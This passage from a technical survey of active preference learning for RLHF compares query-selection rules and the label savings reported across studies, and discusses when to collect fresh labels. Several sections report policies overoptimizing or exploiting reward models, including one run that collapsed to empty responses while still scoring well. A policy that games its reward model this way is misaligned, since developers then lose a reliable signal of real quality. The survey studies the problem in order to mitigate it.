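If M is the current matrix, adding a comparison multiplies its determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) vᵀM⁻¹v. A pair therefore scores highly when its responses differ in ways that earlier labels barely cover (large vᵀM⁻¹v) and the outcome is uncertain (p near 1/2).

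In the earlier example, the two features are list formatting and legal jargon, and M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A toss-up between responses that differ by one unit of list formatting raises the logarithm of the determinant by 0.0025. A toss-up between responses that differ by one unit of jargon raises it by 0.118, nearly 50 times as much. If the model instead gave one response in the jargon comparison a 90% chance of being preferred, the increase would be 0.044.

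For a deep network, the calculation is only a local approximation, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn that researchers have not fully studied how accurate it is. Retraining the whole network also changes the features, so the developer has to recompute M.

The same mathematics can help choose labelers. One model multiplies the reward difference by each labeler's reliability factor, so the information from a label grows with the square of that factor. On a near-tie, a labeler with a factor of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a factor of 1, which would justify paying up to four times as much per label. Reliability varies with the subject, so the developer would have to estimate it separately for, say, medical and coding questions.

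### Zhao and Jun's case against standard designs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these designs have the wrong objective. A reward model has to identify the better response, not measure exactly how much better it is. If the confidence interval for the reward difference lies entirely above or below zero, the preferred response is already clear, however wide the interval is. Neither D-optimal design nor G-optimal design, which is meant to shrink the widest interval, takes this into account.

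Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|.

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. The table compares the rules on three pairs. The D-optimal score is p(1 − p) times the squared half-width, which ranks pairs in the same order as the determinant.

| | Estimated difference | Half-width | Interval | D-optimal score | Zhao and Jun's score |
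| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | 3.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 to 5.00 | 0.181 | −1.00 |
| Pair 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.50 to 1.10 | 0.156 | 0.50 |
| Pair 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

D-optimal design picks pair 1, whose winner is already clear. The least-confident rule picks pair 3, which is close to a true tie. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 2, where a few labels could identify the winner.

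Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. It starts with a warm-up round, then repeatedly labels the pairs it has not settled and drops each one once its estimated difference is large enough. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ, the final reward model identifies the preferred response in every pair of a fixed pool. The number of labels depends mainly on

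ρ* = min over allocations of { max over pairs of (width² / difference²) },

where an allocation is the share of labels each pair receives, and the widths are those the allocation would produce. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case and did not improve when a particular set of pairs was easy.

They also derive a minimum number of labels that any equally reliable method needs on average. ρ* is at most a constant factor larger than the corresponding quantity in that minimum. This factor is about 1.2 if no true difference exceeds 2 and about 19 if differences reach 5. Logarithmic factors and the warm-up increase the algorithm's total. The algorithm also collects all the labels from its main rounds a second time, because the proof requires data chosen without looking at earlier answers.

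The choice of rule can greatly affect how many labels are needed. Suppose each of d pairs tests a different parameter, and the true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval keeps selecting pairs whose winner is already clear, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

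The theory assumes fixed features, a correct preference model and no exact ties. Its goal also requires many labels for pairs where a mistake would hardly matter. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows roughly as 1/difference², so a pair with a difference of 0.01 needs thousands of times as many as one with a difference of 1. At a difference of 0.01, people would choose the better response only 50.25% of the time. A practical version could stop collecting labels for a pair once its whole interval lies close to zero, such as between −0.2 and 0.2.

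Zhao and Jun also respond to the objection that only the best response matters. They point out that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order. Such errors matter more for reinforcement learning, which uses scores for all the policy's responses, than for best-of-n, which uses only the top one. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

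One of their synthetic tests also shows a weakness of the least-confident rule. Of 100 pairs, 40 were close calls that all differed mainly in the same direction. The rule selected mostly those pairs for labeling, and their labels gave little information about other directions, so the confidence intervals for many easy pairs stayed wide.

### Adding variety

Acquisition rules usually score each pair separately, so a batch sent for labeling can contain many similar pairs. If the ensemble is uncertain about one unusual prompt, 20 similar prompts will also score highly, and the developer may buy 20 labels that provide nearly the same information. When Melo and colleagues selected batches with the information formula, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, although the pool contained roughly 14,000 different prompts.

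A second term rewards variety. It measures how far a prompt lies from its neighbors in the language model's feature space and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of nearby prompts already chosen. The algorithm updates these counts after each pick, without retraining the ensemble, which makes it less likely to choose another prompt from the same neighborhood. With this term, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts until the pool began to run out.

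Melo and colleagues warn that selecting for variety can also favor meaningless prompts, because these may lie far apart in feature space. Removing such prompts before scoring is safer than relying on the selection rule to reject them.

### One ensemble, two opposite uses

Developers can use the same reward-model ensemble to train a policy and to choose which comparisons to send to people. During training, they can subtract the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward so that the policy avoids responses whose rewards are uncertain. When choosing comparisons to label, they should look for those responses.

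In the discussion of ensembles, four members scored the disputed answer 4 and one scored it −1. The variance penalty put it below the sound answer, which all the members scored at about 2. The members' predicted probabilities for this pair have a variance of 0.11, slightly more than for pair B above, so the pair is a good candidate for a label. If people prefer the sound answer, training on that label should lower the disputed answer's score. If they prefer the disputed answer, the members should come closer to agreeing on its score, and the penalty will shrink.

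The developer has to remove the arbitrary constants from the ensemble members' scores before computing a penalty. Choosing a query doesn't require this step because it depends only on differences between scores, where the constants cancel.

The two uses can also interfere with each other. A policy trained with a strong uncertainty penalty will seldom write disputed answers, which leaves few to ask about. More varied sampling can help. Asghari and colleagues sample each token from the five most likely when generating candidates for labeling, but always take the most likely token when evaluating the policy.

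Neither use catches an error that every ensemble member shares, such as overrating lists. The developer should choose some comparisons at random, perhaps 10% to 20%, and add a few that target known habits such as long answers. Random comparisons kept out of training also provide a fair test set, unlike the selected pairs, which were chosen for being unusually hard or clear.

### Settings to fix before buying labels

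The main choices are how many labels to buy at a time, how many candidates to score, and whether to select prompts as well as responses. Published systems differ widely:

| | Labels per round | Choice available | What the rule selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 32 | 100 responses per prompt | Responses |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 128 | 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, two responses each | Prompts with their pairs |
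| Asghari and colleagues | 64 | 16 responses per prompt | Responses |
| Zhao and Jun | 50 | Existing pairs from a public dataset | Prompts with their pairs |

Small batches let each choice benefit from the latest labels, but they require frequent retraining. The Skywork annotators mentioned earlier, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, would finish a batch of 64 in about an hour. Updating the existing models after each batch, as Asghari and colleagues do, could keep up with that pace. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model after every batch, which is practical only with larger batches or small models. The first batch can be random, because a reward model that hasn't been trained on any labels provides no useful basis for choosing comparisons.

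A larger pool gives the rule more pairs to choose from, but also more chances to pick a strange one. Picking the pair with the highest estimated uncertainty out of thousands selects for errors in the uncertainty estimate, just as best-of-n selects for errors in the reward. Generating more candidates also takes more computing time. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt to get one label, which is worthwhile only if labels cost much more than computation.

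Selecting prompts can avoid questions that the model already handles well, but unlike selecting only responses, it can change the mix of prompts. For a summarization task, Muldrew and colleagues ranked 8,192 prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, generated pairs for the top 2,048, and kept the 128 pairs with the largest reward gaps. Their entropy estimate adds up uncertainty over the tokens in a response, so it probably favors prompts with long answers. A developer who selects prompts should check that the chosen mix still resembles what users ask.

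Near-duplicates can also occur within a pair. In one of Asghari's examples, for a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Removing pairs whose two responses mean the same thing is especially important under the least-confident rule, because near-identical responses get a probability close to 0.5.

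Noisy pairs are harder to recognize in advance, because an ensemble trained on few labels may disagree about questions on which people will always be split. The developer can test for this by having a second person label each of 100 selected pairs and 100 random ones. If the two labelers agree much less often on the selected pairs, the developer is probably spending money on noise that the rule selects. With samples of this size, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be chance.

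The developer should set aside some of the labels to compare its selection method with random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage rule this way because candidates from a strong current policy may be informative without further selection. A fair test gives both methods the same prompts, candidate generator, number of labels and training procedure, so that only the choice of comparisons differs.

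## How many labels active querying has saved

Published savings from active querying range from none to more than 90% of the labels, but the figures measure different things. Some researchers compared a selection rule with random choice from the same candidates. Others compared a whole new training system with an older one, so their figures also include savings from the system's other improvements.

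### Robots, video games and summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which clips of simulated robots and Atari games people should compare. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of labels needed on about three quarters of the tasks. On some of the others, it did worse than choosing clips at random. The reward models were trained from scratch, so the ensemble members could differ widely.

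In 2022, Gleave and Irving tried the idea on reward models fine-tuned from a single pretrained language model. They took 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labeled for Stiennon's team, and hid the labels. For each label they revealed, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a rule to pick one. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on 4,096 labels chosen this way.

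The least-confident rule, the greatest-disagreement rule and a single-draw version of Thompson sampling each failed to do significantly better than random choice, with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels, on both Reddit posts and news articles.

To find out why, they replaced the human labels with draws from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of each choice. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its errors, at 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The least-confident rule probably failed because it favored pairs on which people were split.

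The experiment could also have missed a moderate saving. With all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model was only 61.8% accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points over five seeds. At the rate Stiennon's team measured, doubling the labels adds about 1 point, so a rule that halved the number of labels needed might have gone unnoticed. The rules also had to choose among existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

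### Positive results in 2024

Dwaracherla and colleagues generated new pairs but used a simulated labeler to compare them. Gemini Nano, a small Google model that stayed fixed, wrote the responses, and the reward model was a set of small heads on its features. The labeler was a separate reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's human comparisons. It predicted about 75% of those comparisons correctly. It sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, so when asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average.

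In the baseline, the simulated labeler compared two random responses to each prompt. To evaluate a reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 responses and measured how often the labeler preferred that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling matched the baseline's 30,000-label result with about a tenth as many labels.

None of this saving came from updating the policy, because Gemini Nano never changed. Much of it probably arose because the baseline used random pairs, while the evaluation used the top-scoring response out of 100. A random pair includes a response from the best 1% only about 2% of the time, far less often than pairs chosen to include such responses. The uncertainty estimates also helped, since a rule that favored high-scoring responses but ignored uncertainty did much worse.

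The tenfold figure may still be too high because all the curves leveled off, which inflates label savings. Each reward model also trained from a store that held only the latest 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling used about 3,000 labels, so nearly all of them were still available, while the baseline had dropped almost 90% of its 30,000. The dropped labels had already shaped the baseline's weights, so it is unclear how much losing them mattered.

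Muldrew and colleagues studied far smaller labeling budgets. They trained a 774-million-parameter model to write positive movie reviews and an 805-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as both labeler and judge. The table compares choosing pairs at random with their rule of choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. The last column estimates how many labels random choice would need to match the rule, by linear interpolation between the measured points.

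| Task | Labels | Win rate, random | Win rate, largest gap | Labels random choice would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | about 450 |
| | 512 | 84% | 87% | about 700 |
| | 768 | 88% | 90% | more than 768 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | about 512 |
| | 384 | 55% | 58% | more than 512 |
| | 512 | 56% | 60% | more than 512 |

On movie reviews, this is a saving of about 43% at 256 labels and 27% at 512. The results for summaries are too noisy to convert into a saving, because random choice gained only 1 point between 256 and 512 labels and the standard errors were about that large. Active querying made no difference for the first 128 labels on either task, since the model had not yet been trained on GPT-4's preferences. Selecting prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, and not the reward gap, was hardly better than random choice.

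Melo and colleagues reused Gleave and Irving's human comparisons. They trained an ensemble of small networks on the features of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, and chose comparisons by combining the ensemble's expected information with a term for variety among prompts. Their reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice to fit held-out Reddit comparisons equally well, and 68% fewer for comparisons of news summaries, which it had not trained on. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the saving on Reddit was 31% to 33%.

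Without the variety term, choosing comparisons by expected information saved no labels on Reddit at any of these sizes, so the earlier negative result probably did not come only from using a small model. The news figure is less certain than the Reddit one because the news test contained just 2,284 comparisons.

A developer might save fewer labels than Melo and colleagues did. They used another 33,083 human comparisons, not counted in their totals, to decide when to stop training each reward model. They did the same for random selection, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with 10,000 labels could not set aside that many. The pool also had six to seven pairs per prompt, so random selection kept picking prompts that already had labels. Labeling only one pair per prompt might achieve some of the saving without active querying, but probably not all of it, since both parts of the querying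 rule contributed when the researchers tested them separately.

These savings were measured only by how well the reward model fits human choices. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward model, so they could not tell whether the same saving would carry over to the policy's responses.

### The tenfold saving of 2026

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest measured saving for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They used the same reward model to evaluate the trained policy on 1,000 new prompts, measuring the probability it assigned to the policy's answer being preferred to the original model's.

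With fewer than 20,000 labels, their complete system matched offline training with 200,000. At five minutes per comparison, that would reduce eight years of one person's work to less than ten months.

The complete system differs from offline training in several ways, and the researchers also tested two systems in between.

| System | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | When the models change |
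| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Original policy | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Random | Retrained from the start after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two of 16 responses at random | Updated after every 64 labels |
| Complete | Current policy | The two of 16 with the greatest disagreement | Updated after every 64 labels |

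Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, and the complete system did best. The difference between the online and complete systems shows how much choosing the queries helps. The complete system also had a larger reward-model head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the other systems.

Asghari and colleagues published the four curves only as a chart, and calculated the tenfold saving only for the complete system against offline training, so that figure combines the gains from online training and from selection. Suppose online training with random pairs needed 50,000 labels to match the offline result. Online training would then account for a fourfold saving, and selection for a further 2.5-fold saving or a little more, since the complete system needed fewer than 20,000 labels. A developer who already trains online should expect only the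 saving from selection.

Some of the gain from online training also comes from how the policy was updated, rather than from fresher labels. The offline system updated its policy on random pairs of responses. The online systems also used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which gets more out of the same reward model. They added a small positive constant to the training signal, which is otherwise the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, minus one half. Without this constant, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier snapshot avoided the collapse but gave worse results than adding the constant.

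The researchers saved a snapshot of the offline baseline every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, so overoptimization late in the run did not count against the baseline. For a run with 200,000 labels, that means judging about 20 snapshots, or 20,000 responses. Simulated judgments take almost no effort, but with human judges, picking the baseline's best snapshot would have taken as many labels as the complete system used for training.

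### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their system with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The largest experiments used 200,000 labels, so the projection extends their system's curve to 5 times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

They fitted each win rate with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Write n₁, a₁ and b₁ for the new system and n₂, a₂ and b₂ for offline training. The two win rates are equal when

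(n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂.

The number of offline labels needed, n₂, is therefore proportional to n₁^(b₁/b₂), and the gain n₂/n₁ is proportional to n₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, b₁/b₂ must be about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 340-fold. A modest error in the fitted slopes would therefore change the estimated gain at 1 million labels by a factor of three.

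The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. Ackermann's argument about reward models that learn only from the reference policy's responses suggests that offline training may level off below that. If it leveled off below the new system's win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it, and the ratio would be infinite. An infinite ratio would reflect the weakness of offline training and would not help a developer estimate how many labels to buy.

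Large multipliers are easier to reach with more labels because returns diminish steeply. Under the √(ln M) law that Aouad and colleagues found for best-of-n, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises the peak gain in reward by only 11%. With 20,000 labels, a method whose peak gain is always 11% higher than the baseline's would therefore match the baseline with 10 times as many labels. With 1 million labels, the same method would match the baseline with 25 times as many.

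### Random pairs from a current policy

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports much less favorable results for selection. The researchers compared choosing pairs at random with choosing them by the combined entropy and reward-gap rule from Muldrew and colleagues, using the same labeling budget for both. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the labelers ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

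Choosing pairs at random gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and labeler, including all six in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. With GPT-5 itself as labeler and judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat its starting point 54.7% of the time when trained on random pairs and 49.0% of the time when trained on selected pairs, so training on selected pairs did not improve it.

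These results compare policies at the end of training, so they would not reveal an early advantage that later disappeared. There are signs of this in the results from Muldrew and colleagues, where their rule's advantage on movie reviews shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. The 2026 runs were much longer, with 625 updates on batches of 64.

Selection did seem to prevent some collapses. The researchers also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. On the harmlessness task with random pairs, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with one labeler and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, its accuracy changed by less than half a point with either labeler.

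In one of the Gemma runs that collapsed, the average response started at 206 characters, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model still scored the policy higher than its starting point more than 70% of the time.

But selection did not reliably prevent collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. In one of those three, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, random pairs caused no loss. Each combination had only three seeds, so a single collapsed run could produce an average loss of this size. The evidence that selection protects small models is therefore weak, and a KL penalty or a better reward model would address collapse more directly.

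Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. This is a serious delay when an AI model supplies the labels in seconds. It would matter much less with human labelers, because three extra minutes on one GPU is less than a person typically needs for a single comparison.

### Selecting for gaps in quality

In 2026, Melikidze and colleagues found large savings with rules designed to pick pairs of responses of very unequal quality. An AI judge labeled one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts, and the researchers used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model of the same size. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from their two new rules outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of 83% to 92% of the labels.

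The next table shows the improvement over the starting model with the full set of prompts. Policies are scored by their average over four benchmarks, and reward models by RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise.

| How the pairs were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest disagreement | +1.6 | +29.7 |
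| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The older active rules produced a worse policy than random choice did. They included double Thompson sampling, which had saved 90% of the labels in a 2024 experiment. That experiment used the labels differently, to train a reward model for picking among 100 responses, where it helps to know exactly which of the good responses is best.

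The method in the last row always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best policy. Most of the saving for DPO therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the two responses, which a developer can sometimes get without asking annotators.

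This shortcut produced by far the worst reward model, and its policies did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with either of two similar methods, IPO and SimPO. It also works only where the larger model is better by the developer's own standard, which a developer collecting preferences about tone or medical caution can't assume. The two new rules held up better across training methods, but more than half of their advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers.

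The saving for reward models was much smaller. It took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset of about 60,000 built without active selection, a saving of one third. Melo and colleagues measured the same saving with human labels on Reddit summaries.

Zhao and Jun recommend nearly the opposite kind of pair, one whose winner is still in doubt, and report better reward models and best-of-n results than with existing rules. DPO may explain part of the conflict. In Zhao and Jun's theory, a label is useful for what it reveals about the reward, but a DPO update also pushes the policy toward the winning response and away from the losing one, which can help even when the winner was predictable. This effect does not explain why DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model, though less noisy labels might. Nobody has tested both rules on the same pool.

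### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Online training and active selection have partly the same effect, because both shift the labels toward responses that an optimized policy would give. Selection can therefore save many labels when a fixed model writes the responses, as in the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano. It adds less when the current policy writes them, because random pairs already contain many such responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives the same explanation for its negative result.

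Taking responses from the latest policy can't be the whole explanation for the negative result, because Muldrew and colleagues did the same and still beat random choice, though with smaller models and at most 768 labels. Asghari and colleagues also found that selection added a further gain to online training. In their experiments, online training without a reward model was only somewhat better than offline training. The negative result comes from online DPO, which has no separate reward model, so it may be weak evidence about systems that have one.

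The quality of the uncertainty estimates is another likely cause. The ensemble members in the 2022 experiment all came from one pretrained model and ended up too similar. The later Google DeepMind systems used methods that keep the members different. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalized each of ten heads for moving away from its own random starting weights. Asghari and colleagues used 100 heads and added the output of a small, fixed random network to each head's score. The heads therefore keep disagreeing about responses on which the labels provide little information.

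Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested how good their uncertainty estimates were. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model did, but it was much better at predicting several labels jointly. Joint prediction depends on estimating which predictions are likely to be wrong together, and a selection rule needs that same information. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* used no ensemble and relied on the entropy of the policy's responses and the size of the predicted reward gap. Neither measure distinguishes a lack of knowledge from real disagreement among people.

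The saving also depends on how varied the pool is, because random choice is a weaker baseline when the pool contains many near-duplicates than when every prompt is different. Melo and colleagues blame redundant selections for the failure of earlier attempts. That explanation fits their own test of expected information, in which they chose whole batches from a pool with many pairs per prompt. It is less convincing for the 2022 failure, because Gleave and Irving drew a fresh random group of 16 comparisons for each label, which made repeated prompts much less likely.

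The source of the labels may matter most to someone who has to pay people for them. None of these language-model experiments hired people to judge pairs after a rule chose them. The two that used human labels revealed ones that had already been collected, and found savings of zero and one third on Reddit summaries. The two largest savings in reward-model training came from simulated labelers that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which matches the assumption built into the reward models. People get tired, interpret instructions differently and find some pairs harder than others, and a rule that seeks out difficult pairs may make these problems worse.

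The simulated labelers also served as judges, so a system that learned a labeler's biases from fewer labels would count as more efficient.

The experiments with human labels were also limited because their querying rules could not select new responses for labeling, which is where the simulated savings were largest. The saving with paid labelers could therefore be well above one third. Until someone measures it, a developer who buys human labels for a reward model should budget for a saving of no more than about a third.

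The table gives each saving as a share of the baseline's labels.

| Test | Model trained | Labeler | Baseline | Labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleave and Irving | 417-million-parameter reward model | People, existing labels | Random choice from the same pool | None detected |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward-model heads on Gemini Nano | Simulated | Random pairs from a fixed model | About 90% |
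| Muldrew and colleagues | Policies of 774 and 805 million parameters | GPT-4 | Random pairs from the latest policy | About 27% to 43% on reviews, unclear on summaries |
| Melo and colleagues | Reward models on 7 to 140 billion parameters | People, existing labels | Random choice from the same pool | 31% to 33% on Reddit, 68% on news |
| Asghari and colleagues | 9-billion-parameter policy | Simulated | Offline training | More than 90%, including the gain from online training |
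| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs from the current policy | No consistent saving |
| Melikidze and colleagues, policy | 8-billion-parameter policy | AI judge | Random pairs from 30 models | 83% to 92% |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model | AI judge | Full dataset without active selection | About 33% |

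## Deciding when to collect new labels

KL penalties and uncertainty estimates let a developer go longer without labels on the current policy's responses, but the developer will eventually need them. Whether a new round of labels is worth paying for depends on how much it adds and what it costs.

### What a fresh round could add

Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from their reinforcement learning law, which gives a gold reward of d(α − β ln d) at a distance of d = √KL. Split the distance into k equal rounds, and before each round collect labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

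R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Relabeling over k rounds therefore adds β · d · ln k to the gold reward. In the earlier example (α = 1, β = 0.5, d = 2.72), the gold reward reaches about 1.36 with one round, 2.30 with two, 2.85 with three and 3.24 with four, all over the same distance. Each round adds less than the one before. In contrast, under the √(ln M) law that Aouad and colleagues found for best-of-n, going from 10,000 to 40,000 labels on the reference policy's responses would raise the peak by only about 7%.

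The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the reference policy. That probably takes about as many fresh labels each time. The 3.24 therefore assumes four full batches of labels, not one batch split into four. The estimate also assumes that distances add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs, but they did not test repeated rounds.

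The formula fails for very short rounds. The law has an infinite slope at zero distance, so the predicted reward grows without limit as k increases. The σ√(2K) limit on the gain for normally distributed rewards gives a rough ceiling. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 at the start of each round, the predicted gain in the example exceeds that ceiling with seven or more rounds, each covering about 0.15 nats or less. The formula probably starts to overestimate the gain well before seven rounds.

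### Fresh human labels against old ones

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers collected human labels in repeated rounds. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the original data, but the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

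A controlled test removed both advantages. The researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other's reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among the original data, best-of-n responses, and responses from policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

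This is the best evidence that fresh labels are more useful than additional old ones, because people supplied the labels and judged the results. But it overstates what a developer starting from nothing could do with 44,000 labels, since the policies that wrote the newest responses had learned from more labels than that. The researchers also published the result as rating curves, which don't show how many labels a developer would save.

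*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) shows how quickly labels can become outdated in a product. It describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with annotators on batches of comparisons from late 2024.

| Newest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
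| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month. Harder pairs in October don't fully explain the drop, because a reward model trained on some of that batch's labels reached 72.1%. Adding new labels did little or no harm to accuracy on old batches, which is a good reason to keep the old labels. The policy, the users and their characters all changed from month to month, so policy drift explains only part of the drop.

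### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed the process over four rounds with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the simulated labeler had 7 billion. In each round, the labeler compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Most results cover eight random seeds.

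In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. The gains leveled off after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 labels was less effective but still much better than the first round, which used the same number, so some of the benefit came from fresher responses rather than more data. Averaging the scores or weights of old and new reward models gave no clear advantage over using the newest one, although averaging scores did better with the larger reward models.

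Restarting from the base policy in every round was the most robust choice, because it discarded whatever the policy had learned by exploiting earlier reward models. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their responses had also become less varied, which left later training with less to select from. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights helped on average but did not improve the worst runs. However, restarting means repeating the whole optimization every round, and the policy cannot build on earlier progress.

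This seems to conflict with Gao's formula, in which every round continues from the last. The length of the rounds may explain the difference. A round in the four-round example covers about 0.5 nats and ends well before the gold reward peaks, while Wolf and colleagues trained their policies far past that peak. A developer who stops each round early may be able to continue from the same policy. After training past the peak, it is safer to keep the labels and restart from the base policy.

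Shorter rounds help more, as Asghari and colleagues note, but retraining from the start each time soon becomes expensive.

### Which fresh comparisons to buy

Collecting new comparisons by drawing both responses from the newest policy can leave out the comparison that matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible responses, one good and two equally poor. The algorithm favors the poor responses because their advantage over the good one is uncertain. If it then draws both responses from that policy, it keeps comparing the poor ones with each other, and those comparisons give no information about how either compares with the good one.

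They prove that this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL weight λ shrinks. For rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of remaining far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing the new policy with the original reference policy can also fail, because a poor reference response loses almost every time, so the label reveals little.

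Li and Yan instead pair one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their proof covers a small fixed set of responses without prompts, so it does not show how many labels the pairing would save for a language model. Still, it is easy to try, and the same labels show whether the new policy is better than the previous one.

The labels also have to come from outside the system. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that grade their own output. During training, the rank correlation between a frozen grader and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the grader on its own labels brought the correlation back to 0.50 after the first refresh, but only to 0.19 after the fourth. A separate AI judge would probably stay in closer agreement with the panel.

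### Signs that the labels are used up

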